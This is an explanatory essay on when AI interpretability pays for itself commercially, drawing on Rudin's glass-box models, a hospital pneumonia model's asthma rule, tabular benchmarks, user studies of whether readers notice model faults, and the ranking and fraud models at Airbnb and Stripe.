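# When AI interpretability pays for itself commercially and when it is only a cost

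## What interpretability means and how it earns or costs money

Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out why an AI system produced a given output. It was already a problem in the 1970s, when programmers built "expert systems" out of hand-written rules that grew too tangled for users to follow. Interest revived around 2016. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) attributes the revival to the spread of neural networks, a new European data-protection law and industrial buyers who wanted systems they could trust in safety-critical work. Interpretability takes engineers' time and computing, which cost a company money. In return, the company may catch a fault early or win a regulator's approval, but sometimes it gets no measurable benefit.

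### Why a trained model is hard to read

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a risk score or a label. Programmers write the steps of ordinary software themselves, but in machine learning they usually write only a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. If a model has only four or five parameters, a person can still read them to see what it does, such as how many points it adds to a risk score for each missed payment and how many it subtracts for each year in the same job.

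A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and a large one has billions of parameters. Its owner can print out every parameter and still not understand the model, because a single parameter means almost nothing on its own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he attributes part of the difficulty to superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons (its basic computing units), so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic's researchers separated more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion.

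Some models are opaque because their owners keep them secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) distinguishes these from models too complicated for anyone to follow. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is secret in this way. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the vendor published it. Publishing it would take no research, but it would give away what the vendor sells.

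### Three things sold under one name

Vendors and researchers use "interpretable" or "explainable" for at least three different products, and they cost money in different places.

A **readable design** is a system built from the start so that people can follow its working. Rudin's example is a complete model for predicting arrest within two years of release. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts none. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm found it, by searching for the list of rules that minimises

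error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule gets in only if it cuts the error on past cases by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A model like this, for data in tables and with its whole calculation open to inspection, is a glass-box model. Rudin's claim that readability often costs no accuracy is strongest for exactly this sort of data, where each column already means something. For images it is harder even to define what a readable model would be.

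An **after-the-fact explanation** uses a separate method to explain an opaque model's output without changing the model. If a network sorts photographs into dogs and wolves, for example, a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the result, may light up the snow behind the wolves. The engineers then know that the network has learned to recognise snow and will mistake a husky in winter for a wolf. That is useful, but the map doesn't show how the network used the highlighted parts. Rudin prints two nearly identical maps for one photograph, one explaining why the animal might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases.

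**Inspection tools** examine the data, training or internal signals of a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Amodei describes researchers tracing how a language model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the network, a signal for "Dallas" set off a signal for "Texas", which together with "capital" set off "Austin". The researchers could see the intermediate step, "Texas", even though it didn't appear in the answer.

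The three approaches have very different costs. Most of the cost of a readable design comes before launch, and if the design reduces accuracy, the loss lasts as long as the product. An after-the-fact explanation doesn't reduce accuracy, but it uses a little more computing each time it runs and gives engineers a second thing that can break. Rudin complains that they "must troubleshoot two models rather than one". Inspection tools also leave the product unchanged, and a firm can stop paying for them at any time. But they require access to the model's internals and people who know how to use it, which rules them out for many firms that rent their AI from someone else.

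### What comes back and what goes out

The least disputed return on interpretability is finding faults sooner. Rudin worked on a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, using records that included accounting data from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced, and then reprocessing the data.

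Interpretability can lower running costs too. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 robot-learning project whose researchers traced which training demonstrations had hurt the robot's performance. By dropping those demonstrations, they matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original data. The inspection tool saved on training and data collection without making the robot's controller any more readable.

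Some products need certification, meaning approval from a regulator or standards body, before anyone may sell or use them. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that this applies to some safety-critical systems, and that certifiers generally need to understand what they are approving. Lenders face a similar requirement where the law obliges them to give reasons for refusing a loan. In these cases, a company needs interpretability to earn any revenue from the system.

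It is much less clear whether interpretability helps to sell a product that could be sold without it. Beaudouin and colleagues report that customers increasingly treat explanations as a mark of quality, and Amodei hopes that Anthropic can sell them to industries that need them. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) predicts the opposite, arguing that most uses of AI are mundane and that most buyers will choose a cheaper or better-performing model over an explainable one. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what AI developers stand to gain from safety work, expects the research to do little for a developer's reputation among customers, who cannot see it, and more for recruitment, because engineers can. The review also notes that a developer that understands its models well would have an advantage if governments required explanations,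 but that its own progress might encourage governments to require them.

On the cost side Beaudouin and colleagues list seven items:

- designing the explanation, which differs from one application and country to the next
- accuracy lost when a firm picks a simpler model
- creating and storing a log of each decision
- trade secrets that rivals can learn from
- help to fraudsters, who can study how a detection system works, and other conflicts with security or privacy
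- lost freedom to decide differently next time, since a stated reason invites people to hold the firm to it
- slower arrival on the market

They borrow the example of a smart toaster from earlier authors. If the manufacturer had to make it explain why the bread was ready, the engineering work and legal worry might be enough to make the company abandon the product. They also cite findings from Britain's data-protection regulator, which heard from organisations that cost and resources were their main reason for not giving explanations. Hardly anyone has put figures on the seven items. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, calls research on the economics of explanations "sparse".

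Rudin identifies another cost, which applies only to companies that charge for each prediction. They could lose their whole business to a three-line rule list that anyone can copy.

### A break-even sum

These items fit into one calculation, best done per year, with one-off costs spread over the life of the model:

Net return = (faults per year × hours saved per fault × hourly cost) + running costs saved + profit from markets otherwise closed − (value of performance lost + computing + staff + cost of delay)

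Here it is for two imaginary firms. The lender replaces an opaque credit model with a glass-box model and can then offer loans in a market where it must give reasons. The consumer app recommends recipes, and its owner is considering a simpler, readable recommender that shows users why each dish came up. **All the figures are invented.**

| Per year | Lender | Recipe app |
|---|---|---|
| Faults × hours × hourly cost | 40 × 25 × $120 = $120,000 | 60 × 10 × $120 = $72,000 |
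| Running costs saved | $30,000 | $0 |
| Profit from markets otherwise closed | $900,000 | $0 |
| Value of performance lost | −$400,000 | −$300,000 |
| Computing | −$20,000 | −$80,000 |
| Staff | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Cost of delay | −$100,000 | −$150,000 |
| **Net return** | **+$280,000** | **−$708,000** |

The two firms spend almost the same amount, $770,000 and $780,000, but they differ in the third row. Without the closed market, the lender would lose $620,000 a year, and debugging would fall far short of covering the gap. The app company has no such market, so to break even on saved hours alone it would need to find and fix about 650 faults a year. It currently fixes 60.

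A cheaper option for the app's owner is to keep the opaque recommender and pay for an occasional inspection of its training data. If this cost $55,000 in staff and computing, delayed nothing and saved the same hours, the owner would gain $17,000. So whether interpretability makes or loses money depends on the kind of interpretability as well as on the industry.

Two of the terms are easy to get wrong. "Performance lost" may be zero, or even a gain, if reading the model leads to better data, as it did in New York. "Hours saved" can be negative, because people take time to read explanations.

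### Returns that reach someone else

The calculation includes only the costs and savings that fall on the firm paying for interpretability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a maker of delivery robots could spend $500,000 a year on a readable design and prevent ten accidents a year that would each do $200,000 of harm. Society as a whole would be $1.5 million a year better off. But if courts and insurers make the company bear only 15% of the harm its robots do, it saves $300,000 and loses $200,000 overall. The design pays for itself only if the company bears at least a quarter of the harm.

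Rudin describes a real case of this kind, the COMPAS questionnaire, which court staff fill in by hand. If they mistype 1% of the answers, and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one. A prisoner may spend extra years in prison because of a typing mistake that nobody can trace through a secret formula, while the vendor loses nothing. A shorter, public model would make such mistakes rarer and easier to spot. Defendants would get most of the benefit, and the vendor would lose its product.

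Company accounts reflect the same split. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company's share prospectus contains little about the risks to everybody else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The omission is not improper, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it shows that a firm has to account for investors' losses and not for those of the public.

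Sometimes other firms benefit instead, and whoever paid for the research has no way to charge them. For example, researchers studying transformers, the standard design for language models, discovered induction heads, mechanisms that help a model pick up patterns from its input. According to Orgad and colleagues, that finding directly influenced Mamba, a competing design from a different group.

A firm can also gain from using a readable model while the public loses. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of them. Banks give the need for explanations as one reason for not adopting better detection systems. If a more opaque model would catch more of the money, a bank that keeps its readable model satisfies its regulator but lets more criminal transfers through. Beaudouin and colleagues therefore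 want explanations only where the total benefit to society exceeds the total cost, a test that no single firm has much reason to apply.

### What counts as evidence

Most statements about the value of interpretability come from people with something to sell or a field to defend, and these are the weakest evidence. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, promises better grounds for decisions, lower liability risks and more trust, but gives no figures. These benefits may be real, but we can't include them in the sum above without numbers.

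Two leading laboratories have narrowed the ambitions of their interpretability research. Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could tackle directly, with measured feedback on progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term plan to understand models fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the cause of unwanted behaviour. These accounts deserve more weight because neither team had an obvious reason to play down its earlier programme. But both teams were choosing research for its effect on safety, and neither estimated what the results were worth in money.

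A regulator's decision to approve or reject a product is better evidence, because it is public and has financial consequences. Interpretability may still not have been the reason for the decision. The way to check is to see whether the same regulator approved rival products that were opaque.

The best evidence is a measurement of time or money in real work, compared with the cheapest alternative. Researchers tend to leave out that comparison. Orgad and colleagues object that researchers often test interpretability methods only against one another, and point to a benchmark on which plain prompting or further training often steered language models better than the interpretability methods did. They write that developers who simply want a better model need decisive evidence that these methods beat the alternatives for little extra effort, and that for many lines of research this evidence does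 not exist.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) shows how a proper comparison can change how useful explanations appear. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, 500 under each condition. With the transaction data alone, they averaged 79.2 seconds per decision, including ten minutes added for each case they passed to a senior colleague. Adding a model's fraud score cut the average to 51.3 seconds. Adding an after-the-fact explanation of the score raised it again, to between 57.7 and 67.3 seconds depending on the method, a statistically significant slowdown for two of the three methods. The revenue lost through wrong decisions did not change significantly. Explanations built from randomly chosen factors did about as well as the real ones.

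The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with a real explanation added, so a satisfaction survey would have favored the explanations. In an earlier experiment, the same analysts were also more accurate with explanations, but half the purchases in that sample were fraudulent, compared with a true share of 15%, and the experiment ignored how much each purchase was worth. The exact delays are uncertain because there were only three analysts and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. If the measurements are right, the slowest method added 16 seconds to each decision, or about 444 hours of paid work over 100,000 reviews.

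## A hospital's pneumonia model and the accuracy of glass-box models

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Each model estimated a patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) applied a glass-box model to the same records, hoping it would be both accurate and readable.

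### The asthma rule

Researchers usually score such models by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On another, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, the neural network's lead was only about 0.02.

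The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but anyone could read its rules. One was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the doctors needed to know the risk before deciding on treatment. Applying the rule would have meant sending asthmatics home because earlier asthmatics had done well in intensive care.

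The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, although they couldn't read it to check. They knew several ways to fix this fault, such as removing asthma from the data, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received prompt, intensive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also made the asthma mistake, but in that model the mistake was a single negative weight that the researchers could change by hand. So they gave up between 0.02 and 0.09 of AUC for protection against errors they couldn't identify. The value of that protection is hard to estimate because nobody tried the network on patients.

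### One curve per variable

The model that Caruana and colleagues built belongs to a family called generalized additive models. These give each variable its own curve and add up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve that training fits to the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves that can bend are useful here because the risk of dying from pneumonia is flat up to age 50 and climbs steeply after 66. An extended version, called a GA2M, adds a few terms for pairs of variables, and people can view each of these terms as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 single-variable terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pair terms.

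To turn the score into a probability, calculate 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of zero means a 50% risk, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Take an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C and very low diastolic blood pressure, and suppose that all the other terms come to zero:

| Term | Points | Running score | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | 10.0% |
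| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Fever | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30.0% |
| Low blood pressure | +1.00 | +0.153 | 53.8% |

The points for fever and blood pressure are round numbers because Caruana and colleagues give only "a full point or more" for fever and up to a full point for blood pressure. A 40-year-old with the same symptoms gets −0.27 for age instead of +0.35, which gives a risk of 38.5%.

The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible term that a doctor could delete or redraw. Deleting a term doesn't shift the average prediction, because each curve averages zero across the training patients. It also doesn't reveal the true risk of an untreated asthmatic, which someone has to supply from medical knowledge.

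Caruana and colleagues found more suspicious terms when they read the rest of the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma, and the 1990s project had missed both. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

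The readable models were at least as accurate as the opaque ones that Caruana and colleagues trained for comparison. They also tested both kinds on a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUC scores:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
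| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison leaves out the old neural network. If that network beat logistic regression by about 0.02, it scored about 0.86, about the same as the best readable model. The readmission model is also less readable than the name of its model family suggests. It has more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk.

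### How large the gap is now

The best-known descendant of this model is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. In ordinary boosting programs such as LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, a single tree can use many variables. An EBM restricts each tree to one variable, or one chosen pair, so all the trees for age add up to a single age curve. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that measuring how certain each curve is normally takes a lot of computing, which makes it hard to know which variables matter.

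The clearest evidence that EBMs lose accuracy comes from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets. It rates methods by Elo, which is based on head-to-head results. A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). When both methods were tuned and several versions of each were combined, LightGBM scored 1532 and the EBM 1292, so LightGBM should beat the EBM about 80% of the time.

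Elo doesn't show how much a method wins by, so TabArena reports the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset falls below a given method's error. The average was 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM, so the EBM's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's.

Since then, a newer kind of opaque model has overtaken boosted trees. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, and they can make predictions for a new table from its example rows without further training. In the October 2026 standings that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, the best method's error was on average 6.6% below that of TabFM, one such model, and 17.1% below LightGBM's. LightGBM's error was therefore about 13% higher than TabFM's. Combining the two comparisons puts the EBM's error about a fifth above TabFM's, though averages like these don't combine exactly. If TabFM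 had an AUC of 0.870 on some problem, LightGBM would have about 0.853 and the EBM about 0.843.

Other comparisons find hardly any gap between EBMs and boosted trees. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had the highest average AUC over 40 datasets, 0.9188 against 0.9174 for LightGBM. Its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM led by 0.9094 to 0.9080.

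In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used health-survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. The EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor. TabICL's extra computing time would cost little for an annual survey, but the cost would be noticeable for a firm that scores millions of cases a day.

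These results suggest that a firm replacing boosted trees with an EBM today would lose between 0 and about 0.01 of AUC on a typical tabular dataset. Compared with the best foundation models, the loss may be nearer 0.03. Whether a loss of 0.01 matters depends on how much money is at stake in each decision, and it might be expensive for a large lender.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. She argues that because data are finite, many different models usually fit them about equally well. She calls the models within a chosen distance of the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model simple enough to read. As evidence, she notes that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, and that a readable model won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring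 contest whose organisers had asked for black boxes.

This makes it likely that an accurate, readable model exists, but somebody still has to find it. Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally hard and requires knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations lack analysts with the right training. The argument also depends on how much loss an organisation accepts. A hospital that accepts a loss of 0.01 has many more models to choose from than a trading firm that accepts none.

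One reply is that some problems don't break down into a separate curve for each variable. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where the outcome depends mainly on many variables acting together. For example, if a drug harms only patients who are old, have weak kidneys and take a certain second drug, a model built from curves for single variables and terms for pairs can only approximate that effect.

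Published research gives this reply some support. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more variables, although their advantage had narrowed over time.

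Rudin would object that benchmarks like TabArena hold the data fixed, whereas a working analyst reads the model, corrects the data and trains again, as Rudin's team did with New York's electrical grid. The heart-attack survey shows how much the data can matter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two columns that recorded likely consequences of heart disease, such as whether the person had had a chest scan. Every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, while the gap between the best and worst of the ten models was less than 0.005.

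But that correction applied equally to all ten models. Once someone finds a bad column, fixing it can help an opaque model too. A firm could train an EBM to check its data, then sell a product that uses boosted trees. It would keep most of the debugging benefit and lose no accuracy but, like the pneumonia researchers, it couldn't be sure the opaque model hadn't learned something worse.

The survey also shows that an opaque model can sometimes be just as easy to repair. With a single cut-off for both sexes, the share of heart attacks the EBM detected was 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. The researchers cut the difference to 1.0 point by editing the model's curves and adjusting the baseline for each sex. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, both for the EBM and for XGBoost, an opaque model.

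Readable models may have an advantage when conditions change after launch. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model that ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 datasets. For 40 datasets, they then withheld whole regions of the data during training, so that the test cases were unlike anything the models had seen. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. The test is artificial, though, and few people would read the whole model, because it includes a term for every pair of variables, which makes 1,225 pairs for a table with 50 columns.

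### Whether people notice the faults

A readable model saves debugging time only if its readers notice what is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two variables or eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. All groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

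People who saw the two-variable model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-variable version, although everyone would have done better by accepting the predicted price.

The researchers then showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole country. It disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The most likely explanation is that the extra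 numbers distracted people from the apartment. The participants were members of the public using a very simple model, so professionals might do better.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data and built six common problems into the exercise. Six participants used a glass-box additive model, and five used SHAP, an after-the-fact method that divides the credit for an opaque model's prediction among its variables.

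On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt as noticing. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a sharp spike in the chart. Four of the 11 noticed it. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The study had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts helped.

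In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately describe what a chart's score axis meant, depending on the chart. Some respondents saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model but, on average, still rated it ready for use.

People using the glass-box charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people using SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. Caruana, who helped to develop these models, co-wrote the study, so its poor overall results are more credible than if a rival had reported them.

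The difference from the pneumonia case is probably due to who read the model. The asthma rule looked wrong to anyone who knew some medicine, whereas most of the 11 data scientists barely knew the census data. In the survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. A firm that wants to catch faults with a readable model should therefore include the time of people who know both the subject and the charts as a staff cost in its break-even calculation.

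## Product teams at Airbnb, Stripe and LinkedIn

Most products built on machine learning don't need anyone's approval, so a team that ranks holiday homes or scores sales prospects can use an opaque model. For these teams, interpretability is worth its cost only if it saves engineers' time or increases sales. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, Zinkevich advises teams to start with an interpretable model such as logistic regression because it is easier to debug.

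Logistic regression predicts a probability, and for any group that one of its yes-or-no variables identifies, the average prediction roughly equals the true average in the training data. Suppose users of an app store installed 4% of the games it showed them. The model's predictions for games should then average about 4%. If they average 9% once the model goes live, the engineers know that something differs between training and live use, and that they should look at games first. A model trained only to rank items doesn't allow this check, because its scores don't estimate probabilities.

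Zinkevich adds that training a deep network can produce a different solution each time, which makes it hard to tell a real improvement from luck. Complexity also slows later releases. But this advice is about the first model, which Zinkevich expects teams to move on from once the simple improvements run out. Some expensive faults have nothing to do with the model. One table feeding Google's app store went six months without an update, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%.

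### Engineers are the main readers

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About twenty were data scientists whose teams had no explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Where organisations did use explanations, it was mostly the engineers who had built the model who read them, to check it before launch. Of eight deployed examples the paper lists, five served engineers, three served other staff, such as loan officers, and none served customers.

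One company was training detectors for drivers' facial expressions. Heat maps showed that its detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and repeatedly selected outliers. Other organisations withheld explanations because they clashed with experts' judgement or might leak private data.

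The interviews show that engineers choose to use explanations, but nobody measured the hours saved. That choice is weak evidence of a benefit on its own, because data scientists missed many of the planted faults in the experiment by Kaur and colleagues. The interviews are also seven years old. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers and product owners at news organisations, still cites the finding about debugging and reports that there is little research on what engineers need from explanations in news recommendation.

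### Airbnb moves to neural networks

Airbnb's search engine ranks homes by how likely a guest is to book them. Its engineers started with a hand-written formula and replaced it with boosted trees, which brought one of the largest jumps in bookings in the company's history. When further work on the trees stopped producing gains, they turned to neural networks. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes the move.

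The first network performed only as well as the trees. Later ones did better, and the final version learned from 1.7 billion pairs of listings, one booked and one not. It also saved some laborious engineering, because it learned which neighbourhoods guests preferred from a simple code for the city and the listing's square on the map. The trees had needed an elaborate program to track this.

The engineers lost their view of what each variable did. Boosted trees aren't a readable design either, but Airbnb had a tool that charted how the trees' predictions changed with one variable, and on the network it produced only confusion. Haldar and colleagues tried four replacements:

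- They tried to divide each score among the inputs, but found no clean way to do it, because the network combines inputs in non-linear ways.
- They removed one variable at a time and retrained. The effect was no bigger than the usual random variation between training runs, possibly because the other variables made up for the missing one.
- They shuffled one variable's values among listings. The number of rooms then appeared to be one of the most important variables, but only because shuffling had created impossible homes, such as a one-room flat for twelve guests. The method did help to identify variables that the network ignored.
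- They compared the listings that the network put at the top with those it put at the bottom. The top ones were cheaper, but their reviews looked much the same, so the network was making little use of reviews.

The engineers could act on what the last method showed. They also found bugs by plotting the data, without looking at the model. Odd spikes in the price chart came from currency errors in some regions and from long stays, which were logged at the monthly price instead of the daily one. They still recommended neural networks "wholeheartedly", but kept boosted trees for medium-sized problems, where they found the trees about as accurate and easier to handle.

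### A readable price term

Two years later, the same team tried making part of the network readable. Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*, had noticed that guests tended to book homes cheaper than the typical result they saw. Had the network failed to learn that guests prefer the cheaper of two otherwise equal homes? The engineers couldn't tell, so they took price out of the network and gave it a term of its own:

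score = network(everything except price) − tanh(w × P + b)

P is the logarithm of the ratio of the listing's price to the median price (after adding 1 to each), and tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. After training, w was 0.33 and b was −0.9. A listing at the median price therefore gets about 0.72 points, one at half that price gets 0.81 and one at double gets 0.59. Anyone can read the effect of price from this formula, but the effect is the same for a beach villa as for a spare room.

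The engineers tested the design against the old ranking on live users, and it reduced bookings by 1.5%. They then tried a network in which price could interact with other variables but a higher price always had to lower the score, and then one that only mildly favoured cheaper homes.

| Design | Average price of results | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, readable price term | −5.7% | −1.5% |
| Higher price must lower the score | not given | −1.6% |
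| Mild push towards cheaper homes | −3.3% | −0.67% |
| Later redesign with two sub-networks | −2.3% | +0.6% |

The fall in bookings in the first row probably came partly from the assumption that cheaper is always better, not just from making the model readable. Haldar and colleagues blame the isolation of price from other variables, which fits the objection that additive models do badly when many variables act together. But bookings fell just as far when price could interact with all the other variables. The team also didn't try a more flexible readable design, such as the glass-box models with pair terms that did well on hospital data.

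After three failures, the engineers tried a simpler kind of explanation. They took one search at a time, varied the price of each listing while holding everything else fixed, and plotted the score. The scores fell as the price rose, which showed that the original network had already learned to prefer cheaper listings. The team had run three costly experiments to teach it this, and might have skipped them all if it had drawn the plots first. This is the best evidence in Airbnb's papers that an after-the-fact explanation can save engineering time, although the papers don't say how much time the experiments took.

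The plots ruled out the wrong diagnosis, but an ordinary breakdown of the data by city suggested a better one. The gap between the prices shown and the prices booked was much larger in less popular cities, so the network's balance of price and quality seemed to be tuned to the busiest destinations. In the redesign, one sub-network turns the search into a description of the ideal home for that trip, and the other describes each listing in the same form. Listings that match the ideal more closely rank higher. Revenue rose by 0.75%, and the time to score the slowest searches fell by a third. New plots showed scores peaking at a particular price for good homes, as the engineers had hoped, though they concede that the plots aren't hard evidence of how the network works.

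Other improvements came from measuring results for separate groups of listings. The ranking was poor for new homes, which had no booking history. When the engineers estimated the missing history using averages from similar homes nearby, bookings of new homes rose by 14% and total bookings by 0.38%. Correcting for guests' habit of focusing on the top of the list raised bookings by 0.7% and revenue by 1.8%.

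Airbnb has since built larger neural rankers. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes one divided into four modules with separate jobs, which made it easier to reuse in other products. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports a test in which the ranking model identified the booked listing 88% of the time, while Airbnb's ranking engineers did so only 70% of the time. People who predict bookings less accurately than the model are less likely to notice when one of its rules is wrong, which makes debugging harder.

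All these accounts come from the teams that built the networks. They give percentages but not money or staff hours, so they don't show whether the loss of interpretability cost Airbnb more than it saved by no longer maintaining the neighbourhood program.

### Stripe gives up its trees

Stripe processes payments for online businesses, and its fraud detector, Radar, scores each payment in less than a tenth of a second. Until mid-2022, Radar combined XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, with a neural network. According to Stripe's 2023 engineering article *How we built it*, the team dropped XGBoost because it was slow to retrain, since its work didn't divide well among many processors, and because it didn't fit with newer methods such as transferring what one model has learned to another. Removing XGBoost without replacing it would have cut recall, the share of fraud that Radar catches, by 1.5%. The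 team considered that unacceptable and designed a network with several parallel branches to make up the loss.

Stripe's less readable model cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours. Engineers could now run experiments several times in a working day that used to run late into the night, and training on ten times as many transactions improved the model further. Saved hours normally count in favour of interpretability in the break-even calculation, but here they came from the less readable model.

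The article describes the difficulty of explaining a neural network as a tradeoff the team "came to accept". The team's decision to give up some ease of explanation rather than 1.5% of recall is a better guide to its priorities than the article's heading "Explanation matters as much as detection". But the opacity also led engineers to waste effort. They once added a variable that marked businesses under a coordinated attack, and it helped less than they expected because the model was already detecting the pattern. Airbnb's team had wasted effort on price in the same way.

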